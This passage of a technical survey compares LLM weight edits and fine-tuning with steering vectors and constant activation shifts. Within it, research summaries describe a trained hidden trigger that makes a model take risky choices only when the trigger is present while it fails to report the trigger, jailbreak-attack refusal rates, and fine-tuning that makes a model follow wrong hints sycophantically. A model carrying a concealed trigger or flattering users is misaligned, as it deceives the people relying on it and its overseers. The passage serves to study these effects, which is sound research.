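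Kunda and colleagues trained adapters for three writing styles: answering through an elaborate analogy, using bullet points, and using pompous, archaic language. They steered three models towards every combination of the styles and used a classifier to check for each requested style. The vectors averaged 46.4% with HeRD-Merging and 42.6% with plain addition of the adapters when steering was applied at one layer. Linear-AcT, the best of five other steering methods, scored 30.3%, and steering with the average difference between examples with and without the style scored 27.4%.

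Most of this lead came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where HeRD-Merging scored 64.7% and the best other method scored 25.4%. The scores were closer on Mistral-7B (42.5% and 39.2%) and Gemma-4-E2B (32.0% and 31.3%). The other methods used settings from their original papers. Some of their sample outputs were gibberish, which suggests that those settings were too strong for these models.

A better test of the approximation compares the vectors with the weight edits they came from. The first two rows of the table use the same adapters, which Kunda and colleagues added together.

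| Requested styles present | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-4-E2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight edit | 89.4% | 76.7% | 68.5% |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 76.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% |
| Constant vector, one layer | 55.4% | 40.7% | 31.8% |

Constant vectors at all layers kept most of the effect on Qwen but less than half on the other two models. The loss also depended on the style. On Mistral, the weight edit produced analogies in 77.5% of the answers that called for them and bullet points in 91.2%, while constant vectors at all layers produced analogies in 0.3% and bullet points in 64.1%. We would expect this difference if the loss comes from variation across inputs, because an analogy has to fit the question, while bullet points may need a similar activation change for any question.

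Curvature could also explain part of the loss, because the experiments used adapters at their full trained strength. Adding each prompt's own derivative instead of the average would remove the error from variation between prompts and show how much of the loss is due to curvature.

### When a change is too large

Whether a change is small depends on the size of the residual stream. Adila and colleagues prove that if two streams differ by a vector of length ε, their LayerNorm outputs differ by at most ε divided by the smaller of the two streams' standard deviations. A shift of length 1 therefore changes the next component's input by at most 0.1 if that standard deviation is 10, and by at most 2 if it is 0.5.

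The accuracy of the linear approximation also depends on how close the units are to switching on or off. For a SiLU unit with a score of 0, raising the score by 0.2 increases φ by 0.11, and the linear approximation gives 0.1. Raising the score by 2 increases φ by 1.76, but the approximation gives only 1.

Both papers acknowledge limits of this kind. Adila and colleagues write that their correspondence is local and may fail when changes are large. Their main check compared linear and nonlinear rules on Winogrande, where the two performed about equally in Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. They take this as support for the first-order analysis, but the support is weak because the experiment shows only that the shift can be a linear function of the activation, and such a shift can still be large. Kunda and colleagues note that the success of HeRD-Merging depends on the adapters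 it starts from, and suggest penalising curvature while training the adapters.

Other research is mixed on whether ordinary fine-tuning stays within the linear range. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites experiments that support a linear approximation for pretrained language models. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point often gives roughly the average of their activations at each layer. This suggests that activations can change almost linearly with the weights, even over the distance between two fine-tuned models. But this result concerns each input separately, so it doesn't imply that the change is the same across inputs.

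Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured the error in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a text classifier with 125 million parameters, with LoRA and compared its predictions with those of a linearised copy. On a sentiment task, the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was 0.54, where zero means they agree. The divergence between a certain prediction and an even split between two classes is 0.69, so the linear model was a poor substitute. A strong penalty on moving away from the original weights reduced the divergence to 0.32, but accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. On a grammar task, a moderate penalty reduced the divergence from 0.21 to 0.14 with almost no loss of accuracy.

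Errors can also build up across layers, because each layer receives a stream that earlier approximations have already changed. *LARA* (2026) shows a related effect with small trained modules that add corrections to the residual stream. As the modules' strength rose from 0 to the trained value of 1, the model's prediction error moved smoothly from its original value to its trained one. Beyond 1, a single module degraded the model gently, but modules at many layers overshot by more. Kunda and colleagues found that steering Mistral at all layers worked worse than steering at one, which may have a similar cause.

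## Turning an activation change into a weight edit, for one input and for many

The first-order methods turn a weight edit into a steering vector and lose accuracy on the way. In the opposite direction, an exact conversion always exists for a single input. Let x be a nonzero input to a layer with weight matrix W, and suppose an intervention shifts it to x + δ. The rank-one edit

ΔW = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

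makes the layer respond to the unshifted x as the original layer responds to x + δ, because xᵀx = ‖x‖²:

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + Wδ = W(x + δ)

Replacing Wδ in the formula with any vector d shifts the layer's output by d instead. Since this works for every d, a match on one input is very weak evidence that a weight edit and an intervention are similar. On another input x′, the intervention still adds Wδ to the output, but the edit adds Wδ multiplied by x·x′/‖x‖².

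For example, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let x = (1, 2) and δ = (2, 0). Then Wδ = (2, 2) and ‖x‖² = 5, so the edited matrix has the rows (1.4, 1.8) and (1.4, −0.2). It maps x to (5, 1), and the original matrix maps x + δ = (3, 2) to the same vector. On most other inputs, the weight edit and the activation change give different outputs.

| Input | Gate | Edit adds to the output | Intervention adds to the output |
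| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| (2, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| (2, 4) | 2 | (4, 4) | (2, 2) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−2, −2) | (2, 2) |

A single weight edit ΔW can produce any desired output shift for each of several inputs if the inputs are linearly independent. A layer with 768-dimensional inputs allows at most 768 independent inputs. Any further input is a linear combination of those 768, so its shift is already determined by linearity. For example, if x₃ = x₁ + x₂, the shift for x₃ must be the sum of the shifts for x₁ and x₂.

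### Replacing a prompt with a weight edit

Within a block, earlier text affects a later token only through attention. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) uses this to replace part of a prompt, such as an instruction, with an edit to the MLP. At a given later token, attention passes the MLP the vector a without the instruction and a + δ with it. In a block without skip connections, adding Wδaᵀ/‖a‖² to the MLP's first matrix W makes the block's output at that token the same as if the instruction were there.

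Dherin and colleagues prove that, of all the edits that give the MLP's units the same inputs, this edit has the smallest sum of squared entries. It also leaves the layer's response to any vector perpendicular to a unchanged. Other rank-one edits of the form Wδwᵀ/(w·a), where w is any vector not perpendicular to a, produce the same inputs for this token.

ROME's fact edits have this form too, with w = C⁻¹kₛ. The smallest edit would use w = kₛ, but it would affect other text much more.

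A skip connection also carries δ around the MLP, and an edit to W can't reproduce it there. The full theorem therefore adds δ to the bias of the MLP's last layer. In a deep model, each block gets its own weight edit and bias change, so its output matches the original before the next block runs.

Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to pre-norm blocks and to every position in the text. Let f be the MLP's normalised input without the context, and g its input with it. The two changes are

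ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖² and Δb = (stream before the MLP with context) − (stream without it)

In their version, g can belong to a different token from f, so the edited block receives one token and produces the output for another. This works because the formula holds for any vectors f and g, as long as f isn't zero, and doesn't depend on attention or on what the prompt means. The theorem is therefore not evidence that a transformer handles prompts by doing something similar to editing its weights.

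Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the model never computes these edits. They also describe the edits as steps of gradient descent, one for each token of the prompt, but point out that any sequence of weight changes can be described this way. Their experiment provides stronger evidence that the edits resemble training. They trained a transformer to do linear regression from examples in its prompt and found that the edits pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradients from fine-tuning on those examples. The edits and fine-tuning also reduced the error in similar ways.

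Llama-style models have no output bias to hold the second change, so Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, put it in the down-projection. If the units' activations are m and the stream must shift by d, the edit adds dmᵀ/‖m‖² to the down-projection matrix. This replaces a constant bias with another gated edit, which produces the correct shift for this m but generally not for others.

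Gemma also has a norm after the down-projection, which limits the length of the vector the MLP can add to the residual stream. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore change the norm's gains too, and prove that an exact edit can be impossible if the gains stay fixed. Computing the new gains requires dividing by the entries of the MLP's normalised output, some of which are close to zero. In Gemma 3 1B at 32-bit precision, the edited model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. At bfloat16, a lower precision common in practice, 87.5% of the tokens agreed, and a numerically more stable version of the edit raised this to 100%.

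These tests used a new set of edits for every token, and computing each set required running the original model on the full prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues note that editing the last block alone would be enough in theory, although rounding errors make this unreliable. It would be enough because the last block's output at the current token determines the next-token probabilities.

### One edit for all tokens

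A single weight edit can't generally replace a prompt exactly. Suppose that, without the instruction, the MLP receives attention outputs a₁, a₂ and a₁ + a₂ at three tokens. With a fixed matrix edit, the shift at the third token must equal the sum of the shifts at the first two, but the shifts from softmax attention to the instruction need not add up this way. The problem remains with linear attention, where the instruction adds (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q, a fixed matrix times the current query q, because the MLP receives the attention output, which may not determine q.

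Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, look for the best approximation instead. They run the model on example texts with and without an instruction and record, for each token i, the vector aᵢ without it and the shift δᵢ that it causes. They then replace the token-dependent edits with one "thought vector" and one "thought matrix":

thought vector = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ

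thought matrix M = (Σᵢ δᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The edit adds the vector to the bias of the MLP's last layer and changes the first matrix from W to W(I + M). M is the least-squares solution, which minimizes the sum of ‖Maᵢ − δᵢ‖². Its formula uses the inverse of Σaᵢaᵢᵀ, which exists only if the aᵢ span the whole space. Another formula omits the inverse and requires less computation. This is justified if the aᵢ point equally in all directions, but that is a poor assumption because real inputs share large components.

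Both parts estimate the same shifts, but the vector replaces the instruction's effect that reaches the stream through the skip connection, while the matrix replaces the effect that passes through the MLP. Both are approximations. For example, if activations are one-dimensional, with a = 1 and δ = 1 at one token and a = 2 and δ = 3 at another, the thought vector is 2, which is wrong by 1 at both tokens. The thought matrix is 7/5 = 1.4, which gives shifts of 1.4 and 2.8 and errors of 0.4 and 0.2.

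The mean of the δᵢ is the best constant in squared error, however much the δᵢ vary. Mazzawi and colleagues argue that their formula explains why averaging activations produces good steering vectors, but we can't conclude from the formula that a constant is good enough.

Mazzawi and colleagues report no separate tests of the vector and the matrix, so their experiments don't settle this. They used Gemma 3 1B, which has no bias to hold the vector, so they fitted an edit to the down-projection to approximate the vector. Even the "constant" part of their edit therefore varies with the input. The closest evidence comes from a similar method by Woo and colleagues, in which the matrix change reportedly accounted for most of the performance.

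To test the edits, Mazzawi and colleagues fitted them on five or ten examples per task and then ran the model without the instruction. When the edited model added or multiplied three single-digit numbers, its best accuracy on new problems over ten steps of fitting was 100% with each of five random seeds, the same as with the instruction. It translated single French and Spanish words into English about as well as the prompted model, but it scored 47.6% on naming countries' capitals, compared with 79.0% for the prompted model. The edit for capitals was fitted on five examples, so more data might narrow the gap.

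In the hardest test, the prompt contained an invented dictionary of keys and values that the model couldn't already know. The edited model had to look up values without seeing the dictionary.

| Dictionary entries | Correct, same questions as in fitting | Correct, new question templates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

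The new templates asked for the same values in different words, for example by asking what the dictionary stores under a key. One would expect this drop from edits that match only the inputs used to fit them, because new wording produces different activations, and the edit's gates can be wrong for these. Mazzawi and colleagues suggest that the fitting needs better-tuned regularisation, a penalty on large weight changes.

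More varied examples might also help. When Dherin and colleagues fitted a fixed matrix for a one-layer regression model, the error on new queries fell as they increased the number of example queries from 1 to 100, until it was close to the error on the queries used for fitting. But regression queries all have the same format, so generalising to new ones is easier than generalising to reworded questions.

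### Spreading a steering vector over components

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from steering vectors instead of prompts. For the attention output and the MLP output in each layer, they subtract the average over responses without a behaviour from the average over responses with it. The exact weight edit for adding the resulting vector v would be a change of bias. Steer2Edit instead makes rank-one edits to single components, each of which is either one attention head's part of the output projection or one MLP unit's column. With W for the component's matrix, the edit is

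ΔW = λukᵀ

The derivation chooses u, k and λ in turn. The edit should change nothing perpendicular to v, so u has to be v/‖v‖.

The vector k determines which inputs trigger the edit. Sun and colleagues want the edit to be strongest where the component already writes most along v. On an input h, the component writes u·Wh along u, and the edit adds λ(k·h). These two amounts are perfectly correlated if k is proportional to Wᵀu, so they set k = Wᵀu/‖Wᵀu‖.

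The strength λ depends on g, the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

Here ρ limits the overall size of the edits, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.6, a component with g = 0.2 gets no edit, one with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, and one with g = −0.4 gets λ = −0.5.

Substituting u and k gives a simpler form that also shows how the edit relates to activation interventions:

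ΔW = c uuᵀW, where c = λ/‖Wᵀu‖

This edit has the form NW, so applying the linear rule y → y + c u(u·y) to the component's output y reproduces it exactly. The rule stretches the output along u if c is positive and shrinks it along u if c is between −1 and 0. With c = −1, the edit is weight orthogonalisation of that component.

Steer2Edit is therefore exactly equivalent to an activation intervention, but not to the constant shift it started from. Suppose u = (1, 0) and c = 0.5, and a head writes (2, 1) on one input and (−1, 1) on another. The edit adds (1, 0) on the first input and (−0.5, 0) on the second, where it shifts the output away from the behaviour. A constant shift with the same average would add (0.25, 0) on both inputs.

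The edit's mean effect along u is c times the component's mean output along u. These two factors always have the same sign, so the mean effect is positive. Over the inputs used to compute that mean output, the constant closest to each component's edit is therefore a positive multiple of v, and the rest of the edit is variation around that constant.

### What Steer2Edit gains and costs

Sun and colleagues measured how often models refused harmful requests disguised by two automated attacks, and how accurately they answered questions on mathematics, programming and common sense. For constant steering, the table gives the strength at which the model refused the most attacks.

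| Model | Method | Attacks refused | Accuracy on other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | none | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| | constant steering | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| | Steer2Edit | 97.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| | constant steering | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| | Steer2Edit | 98.2% | 76.0% |

With this improvement, accuracy fell by 16 points on Llama but hardly at all on Qwen. The edit also made the smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat refuse more often. Its refusal rate rose from 60.1% to 66.4% on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and from 49.9% to 88.1% on attacks. When constant steering produced a similar refusal rate on the harmless requests (65.8%), the model refused only 60.5% of the attacks.

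The truthfulness edit raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's TruthfulQA score from 40.3% to 53.1% and lowered its accuracy on other tasks from 65.8% to 62.7%. Sun and colleagues also shortened the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 6,675 to 4,045 tokens per problem on one mathematics test. Their description of its accuracy as comparable seems doubtful for hard questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the edited model scored 44.4%, while with a variant of the edit that left the reasoning longer, it scored 67.5%.

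One of their ablations helps show whether the gate matters. It replaces k with the component's average input μ, so the edit responds to nearly every input. In the next table, the target is attacks refused for the first two models and TruthfulQA accuracy for the others.

| Model | Target, Steer2Edit | Target, k = μ | Other tasks, Steer2Edit | Other tasks, k = μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88.2% | 87.9% | 28.0% | 21.8% |
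| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 73.2% | 77.5% | 40.2% | 34.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 57.0% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.1% | 50.4% | 62.7% | 25.3% |

The less selective edit had a similar effect on the target but did more damage elsewhere in three of the four models, which suggests that the gate mainly protects other abilities. However, the ablation can also reverse the edit's direction. Where a component's average output opposes v, λ is negative, and with k = μ the edit pushes that output further from v on average. Some of the damage could come from this reversal.

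Choosing the right components could also explain part of Steer2Edit's lead over constant steering. AUSteer, which picks individual activations and multiplies them by a fixed factor during the run, came closer to Steer2Edit on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one setting, the model refused 77.2% of attacks with 30.2% accuracy on other tasks, compared with 88.2% and 28.0% for Steer2Edit. Sun and colleagues point out that each method selects its own components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the form of intervention. Storing the average shift of each edited component as a bias would keep the same components and remove only the dependence on the input.

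## How much of fine-tuning a constant shift reproduces

Fine-tuning changes a model's matrices, so it can shift the activations differently on every token. Several research groups have tested how much this freedom matters by leaving the original weights alone and adding constant vectors instead. Their results are easiest to compare as the share of fine-tuning's improvement that the constants reproduce:

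recovered share = (score with constants − original score) / (fine-tuned score − original score)

If the original model scores 20%, the fine-tuned model 60% and the original model with the constants added 50%, the recovered share is 75%. It exceeds 100% when adding the constants raises the score more than fine-tuning does. The recovered share measures behaviour, unlike the constant share defined earlier, which measures activations.

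The result depends on how researchers choose the constants. Some take the average of the shifts that fine-tuning causes, which tests whether those shifts are similar enough across inputs for one vector to replace them. Others train the constants on the task or fit them to the fine-tuned model's outputs. If this works, some set of constants is enough to get the result, but the fine-tuned weights may get it in a different way.

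### Training one vector per layer on mathematics

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train seven models on mathematics problems, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained each model twice, first by changing all the weights, and then, in a separate run, by freezing the original weights and training only one vector per layer, which the model added to the residual stream at every position. For Qwen2.5-14B, the second run trained 245,000 parameters instead of 14.7 billion. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

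| Model | Original | Vectors only | All weights | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 68% |

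Each vector is equivalent to a down-projection bias in these models, so biases alone produced nearly all of the improvement in six of the seven models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, which fell furthest short on MinervaMath, scoring 12.4% with the vectors and 18.4% with full training.

The experiment doesn't show that full training works by adding constants, because the two runs were independent.

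The recovered share also depends on how the original model picks its tokens. In the table, the original models always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding), while the trained models sampled from their probabilities. In their follow-up, Sinii and colleagues report that the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 24.8% with greedy decoding and 14.3% with sampling. Full training reached 43.8% in this experiment, a gain of 19.0 points over the greedy score and 29.5 over the sampled one. Training raises the sampled score partly by making sampling less harmful.

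In the follow-up, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at only one layer at a time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 40% with a vector at one of the best layers, compared with 42.9% with vectors at all layers. It reached only about 21% with a vector at either of two layers near the end of the network, which they traced to the effect of a later norm on the vector.

A vector at the last layer reached 29.4%. This is 24% of the gain from full training measured from the greedy score, but 51% measured from the sampled score. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, the original model improved by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain they attribute to the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector promoted "Step" in the same way but had a smaller effect on accuracy. Some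 of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from starting the answer in a way that leads to a worked solution.

The effect of a trained constant shift also depends on the weights of the model it is added to. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version of that model 94% of the gain it got from vectors trained on it directly. But vectors trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perform worse than it did with no vectors.

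### Fitting constants to a fine-tuned model

A more direct test starts from an existing fine-tuned model and looks for constants that imitate it. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that generate images and videos. A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and removes it over dozens of steps. At each step, it predicts a "velocity", which determines how the noisy image changes.

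Meral and colleagues took eight public models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. The rewards included scores for human preference, for rendering requested text correctly and for showing the right objects. The researchers froze the original version of each model and added vectors to the outputs of its blocks. Without using the reward, they fitted these vectors to make the predicted velocities match those of the trained model as closely as possible.

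Each vector is the same for every prompt, token and random seed it applies to, but the vectors differ between blocks and between early and late steps. Some models also have separate vectors for image and text tokens, and for the passes with the prompt and with an empty prompt. Storing the vectors as biases would therefore require switching between several sets of biases while the model generates an image. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) needs 188 vectors in this scheme, or about 289,000 numbers in total. Using separate vectors for early and late steps made little difference, since one set for all steps gained 1.46 points on the preference score PickScore and two sets gained 1.47.

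The table compares the fitted constants with the average shift that reinforcement learning caused at each block. The last column is for a LoRA that has the same number of parameters as the constants and was fitted to the same velocities.

| Recovered share of the reward gain | Average shift | Fitted constants | Same-size LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SD3.5-M, preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
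| SD3.5-M, PickScore, trained without a penalty for drifting from the original | 70.8% | 95.2% | not tested |
| SD3.5-M, text rendering | 21.5% | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| SD3.5-M, correct objects | 12.2% | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev, preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev, preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% | 97.4% |
| Wan2.1 video, preference (HPSv3) | 59.3% | 111.9% | 69.7% |
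| Wan2.2 video, rule-based score | 60.8% | 89.8% | 82.1% |

On the six image models, fitted constants recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the gain from fine-tuning. There is less evidence on video, because fine-tuning had clearly improved the reward for only two of the six video models that Meral and colleagues examined.

The constants also reproduced side effects that the fit did not target. Training SD3.5-M for PickScore reduced the variation in colour to 55.0% of its original level and the diversity of images for the same prompt to 51.7%. With the constants, these figures were 54.2% and 52.2%. Twenty-five raters preferred images from the model with constants about as often as those from the trained model.

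The constants can recover most of the reward gain without making the original model compute the same thing as the trained one. For text rendering, they recovered 94.4% of the reward gain but closed only 68.9% of the mean squared gap between the two models' velocities. For PickScore, they closed 88.4% of the gap.

Constants imitate the weight changes made by reinforcement learning better than they imitate random changes of roughly comparable effect. Meral and colleagues replaced the trained LoRAs for PickScore and text rendering with random ones and fitted constants to those. The constants reduced the fitting error by 44.0% for PickScore and 32.6% for text rendering, compared with 86.5% and 68.8% for the trained LoRAs.

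The same-size LoRA tests whether input-dependent shifts help when the number of parameters is fixed. The LoRA and the constants did not detectably differ on six of the seven models in this comparison, and the LoRA did much worse on Wan2.1. The FLUX.1-dev comparisons used different prompts from the rest of the table, and on those prompts the constants recovered 92.1% and 99.2%. However, the LoRA had a rank of only one or two and changed the attention output projections, while the constants acted on whole blocks. Its location could have cancelled out an advantage from input dependence. When Meral and colleagues fitted a rank-32 LoRA, with 65 times as many parameters as the constants, it gained 1.57 PickScore points, compared with 1.47 for the constants and 1.61 for the trained model.

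Constants trained directly on SD3.5-M with reinforcement learning, starting from zero, recovered 103.6% of the gain on PickScore and 104.6% on text rendering. So recovering the last few per cent that the fitted constants missed on these two rewards doesn't require a change that depends on the input.

### Why the average shift can be a poor constant

The average shift recovered between 12.2% and 79.0% of the reward gain on the image models, far less than the fitted constants did. The average is the constant closest to the true shifts in squared error, but that error treats all differences in activations equally, while the model's behaviour depends on how they affect later layers.

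For small shifts, let J(x) be the matrix that converts a change in the activation into a change in the output on input x. If fine-tuning shifts the activation by δ(x), then the best constant c for the output minimises

E‖J(x)(δ(x) − c)‖²

If J is the same for every input, the average shift is still a best choice. If J varies, the solution is a weighted average,

c = (E[JᵀJ])⁻¹ E[JᵀJ δ]

provided that the inverse exists. Inputs on which later layers are more sensitive count for more.

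Suppose fine-tuning shifts a one-dimensional activation by 4 on one input and by −2 on another, so the average shift is 1. Increasing the activation by 1 changes the output by 3 on the first input and by 1 on the second. The constant shift that minimizes squared error in the output is then (9 × 4 − 2)/10 = 3.4.

| Constant | Mean squared error in the activation | Mean squared error in the output |
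| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, the average shift | 9 | 45 |
| 3.4, the weighted average | 14.8 | 16.2 |

The weighted average matches the activations less well but the output much better. The discrepancy is harder to predict when the shift is large, because the constant also changes how later layers respond.

An average can also be shorter than a typical shift, because shifts that point in different directions on different inputs partly cancel. This explains part of the PickScore result on SD3.5-M. Meral and colleagues found that the average had nearly the right direction, and that stretching it to the length of the fitted vectors raised its gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors.

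For text rendering, the average had the wrong direction. When they removed from the fitted vectors everything that lay along the average, the rest kept 96% of the gain. The right direction isn't unique either. Fits that started from zero and from the average reached nearly the same gain in text rendering, yet the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

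If an average vector fails to reproduce a behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour needs input-dependent shifts. The first-order steering vectors of Kunda and colleagues were averages, so the same caution applies to them. Constants fitted to the edited model's outputs might have kept more of the weight edit's effect.

### What cosine similarity shows about an adapter

Other researchers examine whether the weight changes from fine-tuning act like a constant shift. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which a model draws conclusions that its training data never states. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then asked it which city this was. In another, they trained it to choose the risky option in many invented scenarios, then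 asked whether it was inclined to take risks. In a third, they trained it on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, then asked it to describe the function.

A rank-64 LoRA on the down-projection of a single MLP was often sufficient. The best layer was 22 for attitudes to risk, 2 for the function 3x + 2 and 15 for the city of Tokyo. On the functions and cities, the single-layer LoRA generalised better than LoRA on the MLPs of all layers, which had almost no success on the test questions.

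To see what the single-layer adapter did, they recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. For almost all of the 780 pairs of vectors, the absolute value of the cosine similarity was close to 1, so they concluded that fine-tuning had essentially added a constant steering vector.

This conclusion goes further than the measurement supports, because absolute cosine similarity ignores the vectors' lengths and signs. A rank-one edit u aᵀ shifts the output by (a·x)u, so any two of its nonzero shifts have an absolute cosine similarity of exactly 1, whatever the value of the gate a·x. But if the gate is 1, −1 and 10 on three inputs, the best constant shift accounts for only 33% of the shifts' mean squared size.

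The test is still informative for a rank-64 adapter, because it shows that an adapter that could have written along 64 different directions wrote almost entirely along one on these tokens. Showing that the adapter also adds a constant amount would require reporting the signed strength at each token, or the constant share, over a larger sample of text.

Wang and colleagues ran a better test by extracting a vector from the adapter and adding it to the original model. For the vector's direction, they used either the main direction of the adapter's shifts or the average of the shifts after scaling each to length 1. They set its strength to the average projection onto that direction. On the function task, these vectors matched LoRA at some early layers, but overall they generalised less well and gave results that varied more between runs. The strength of the adapter's shift may therefore matter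 somewhat, although the worse results could also come from estimating the vector on only 20 tokens.

They also trained vectors from scratch. On the tasks other than a hidden trigger for risky behaviour, these did as well as LoRA or better. But for attitudes to risk, they added the vectors only at the last token before the answer, and for functions and cities, only at the tokens of the code name, such as "City 12345". Choosing the tokens by hand acts as a gate, which a bias cannot provide because it applies at every position. The results on functions and cities therefore show that one vector can carry the missing information about a code name, but not that adding a constant at every position would be enough.

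Wang and colleagues also added the vector before the norm that follows Gemma 3's MLP, so the vector doesn't shift the residual stream by a constant.

On the hidden-trigger task, with both the vector and LoRA, the model learned to make risky choices only when the trigger was present, but it did not learn to report the trigger when asked. A constant vector can have this conditional effect because later layers can respond to it differently in different contexts.

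### Average shifts after narrow fine-tuning

The subject matter of the training data seems to affect the size of a shift's constant part. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. Some had learned false facts about one topic, such as baking, and others to give bad medical or financial advice. For each model, they averaged the change in the middle layer's activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the training.

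When Minder and colleagues converted the averages into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the training topic. An agent based on GPT-5 used these tokens and some steered text to identify the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the tokens and steered text, the best agent identified it in 39% of cases, even though it could question the models ten times as often.

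Narrow fine-tuning shifts activations in a consistent direction even on unrelated text. The steering experiments don't show how much of the new behaviour this shift explains, because they added a scaled-up average of the shift to the fine-tuned model rather than to the original.

Minder and colleagues also ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side and replaced the fine-tuned activation's component along the average shift with the original's. This made prediction worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and better on ordinary text in two. They infer that the shift is a form of overfitting. The replacement removes the entire difference along this direction, including any part that varies between inputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the constant shift. Subtracting the average shift at every token would test the constant alone.

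The proposed explanation is that all the training texts share a topic. If every text is about baking, a constant push towards baking reduces the training loss on all of them, so training doesn't teach the model when the push is appropriate. If half the texts are about something else, the same push increases the loss on those texts. The results fit this explanation. When the model was trained on equal amounts of fine-tuning data and ordinary web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the fine-tuning topic. Even one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. Broad fine-tuning, such as training a model to be a chat assistant, left few traces or none.

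Average shifts can still matter after broad fine-tuning if the inputs are similar. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied multiple-choice questions to which the user adds a hint at a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples of assistant behaviour. They took the difference between the two models' layer-12 activations at the token where the answer begins, and added it to the activations of the original model at that position.

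On 120 further items, the original model with this vector chose the hinted answer 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. A random vector had no such effect. The vector did not reproduce the fine-tuned model as a whole, even though the recovered share appears to be above 100%. Without a hint, the steered model answered 40% of the questions correctly, while the fine-tuned model answered 79% correctly. The test was also not fully independent, since 45 of the 120 items shared a question with the data used to compute the vector.

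Gupta and colleagues also found that original models often follow hints in plain text but rarely give a correct answer in chat format. The vector might therefore work mainly by making the model answer multiple-choice questions in chat format, where it then follows hints as it already tended to do in plain text. This would explain why one vector is enough to produce sycophantic answers but not to restore the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

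### Emergent misalignment

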